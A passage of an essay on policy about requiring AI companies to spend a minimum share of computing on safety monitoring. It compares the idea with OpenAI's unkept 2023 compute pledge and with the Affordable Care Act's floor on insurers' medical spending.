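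Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems so they can check such figures. This would address one weakness of disclosure, that a company can choose a good week to report. But Anthropic wouldn't have to change a figure that the evaluators found too low.

OpenAI has been less precise. In an August interview that thezvi quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. He gave no amount in that remark and didn't separate the two uses, so readers can't tell from it how much extra computing the monitors received.

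In 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Citing about half a dozen sources, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge to the team responsible and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team broke up in less than a year. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify the spending while it was supposed to be happening.

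Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the wording would have limited it, because the 20% referred to the computing the company had in 2023. If that computing had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been only 1.25% of the company's total four years later. To avoid this, a law would have to set the share as a percentage of current computing.

### A spending floor in health insurance

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85% of premiums from large employers, on medical care and improving its quality. Taxes and some fees don't count as premiums. An insurer that spends too little must rebate the difference to its customers, and rebates for the first year totaled about $1.1 billion.

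Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and spends $75 on care. To meet an 80% minimum, it can pay a $5 rebate, cut the premium to $93.75, or spend $5 more on care. The rebate and the lower premium help customers. The extra spending helps them only if it buys useful treatment, not if the insurer just negotiates less hard with hospitals.

The insurer may well prefer to spend more on care, because a percentage limits its margin relative to its premiums but not in dollars. If it spends $80 on care and charges a $100 premium, it keeps $20 for administration and profit. If care rises to $100 and the premium to $125, it keeps $25 and still complies.

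Early results moved in the direction lawmakers wanted. *Impact of Medical Loss Regulation on the Financial Performance of Health Insurers* (McCue, Hall and Liu, 2013) compared insurers' accounts for 2010 and 2011. Among for-profit insurers in the individual market, the median share spent on care rose by seven percentage points, while administrative costs and operating margins each fell by more than two points of premiums. Insurers that covered employers changed much less. A comparison of two years can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes.

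Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, used a better test. They compared insurers that had been far below the minimum with those that had been closer to or above it. The minimum raised spending on claims almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below it, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. Premiums didn't change. Higher spending on claims doesn't show that patients became healthier.

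Federal regulators also found that some insurers had counted overheads, such as office space and marketing, as spending on quality improvement, and tightened the rules in 2022. This happened even though most of the spending required of insurers is documented by invoices from doctors and hospitals. An AI company runs its safety computing on chips it owns or rents, and there may be no outside supplier's bill for an auditor to compare with the company's figures.

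The insurance rule is good evidence that a floor can change what companies spend. It is also a reason to be careful about fixing a percentage when the goal is something other than the spending itself. Insurers could return the money instead of finding a way to use it, but AI companies couldn't do that under a simple 15% rule.

A rule for AI could copy this by letting companies pay any shortfall into a fund for independent testing. In the earlier example, a company with the 1% classifier would owe about 67 cents per million tokens, which would pay for tests instead of unnecessary computation. It would still owe more than a company with a worse and more expensive classifier, so the payment would have to fall when tests showed that the cheaper classifier worked.
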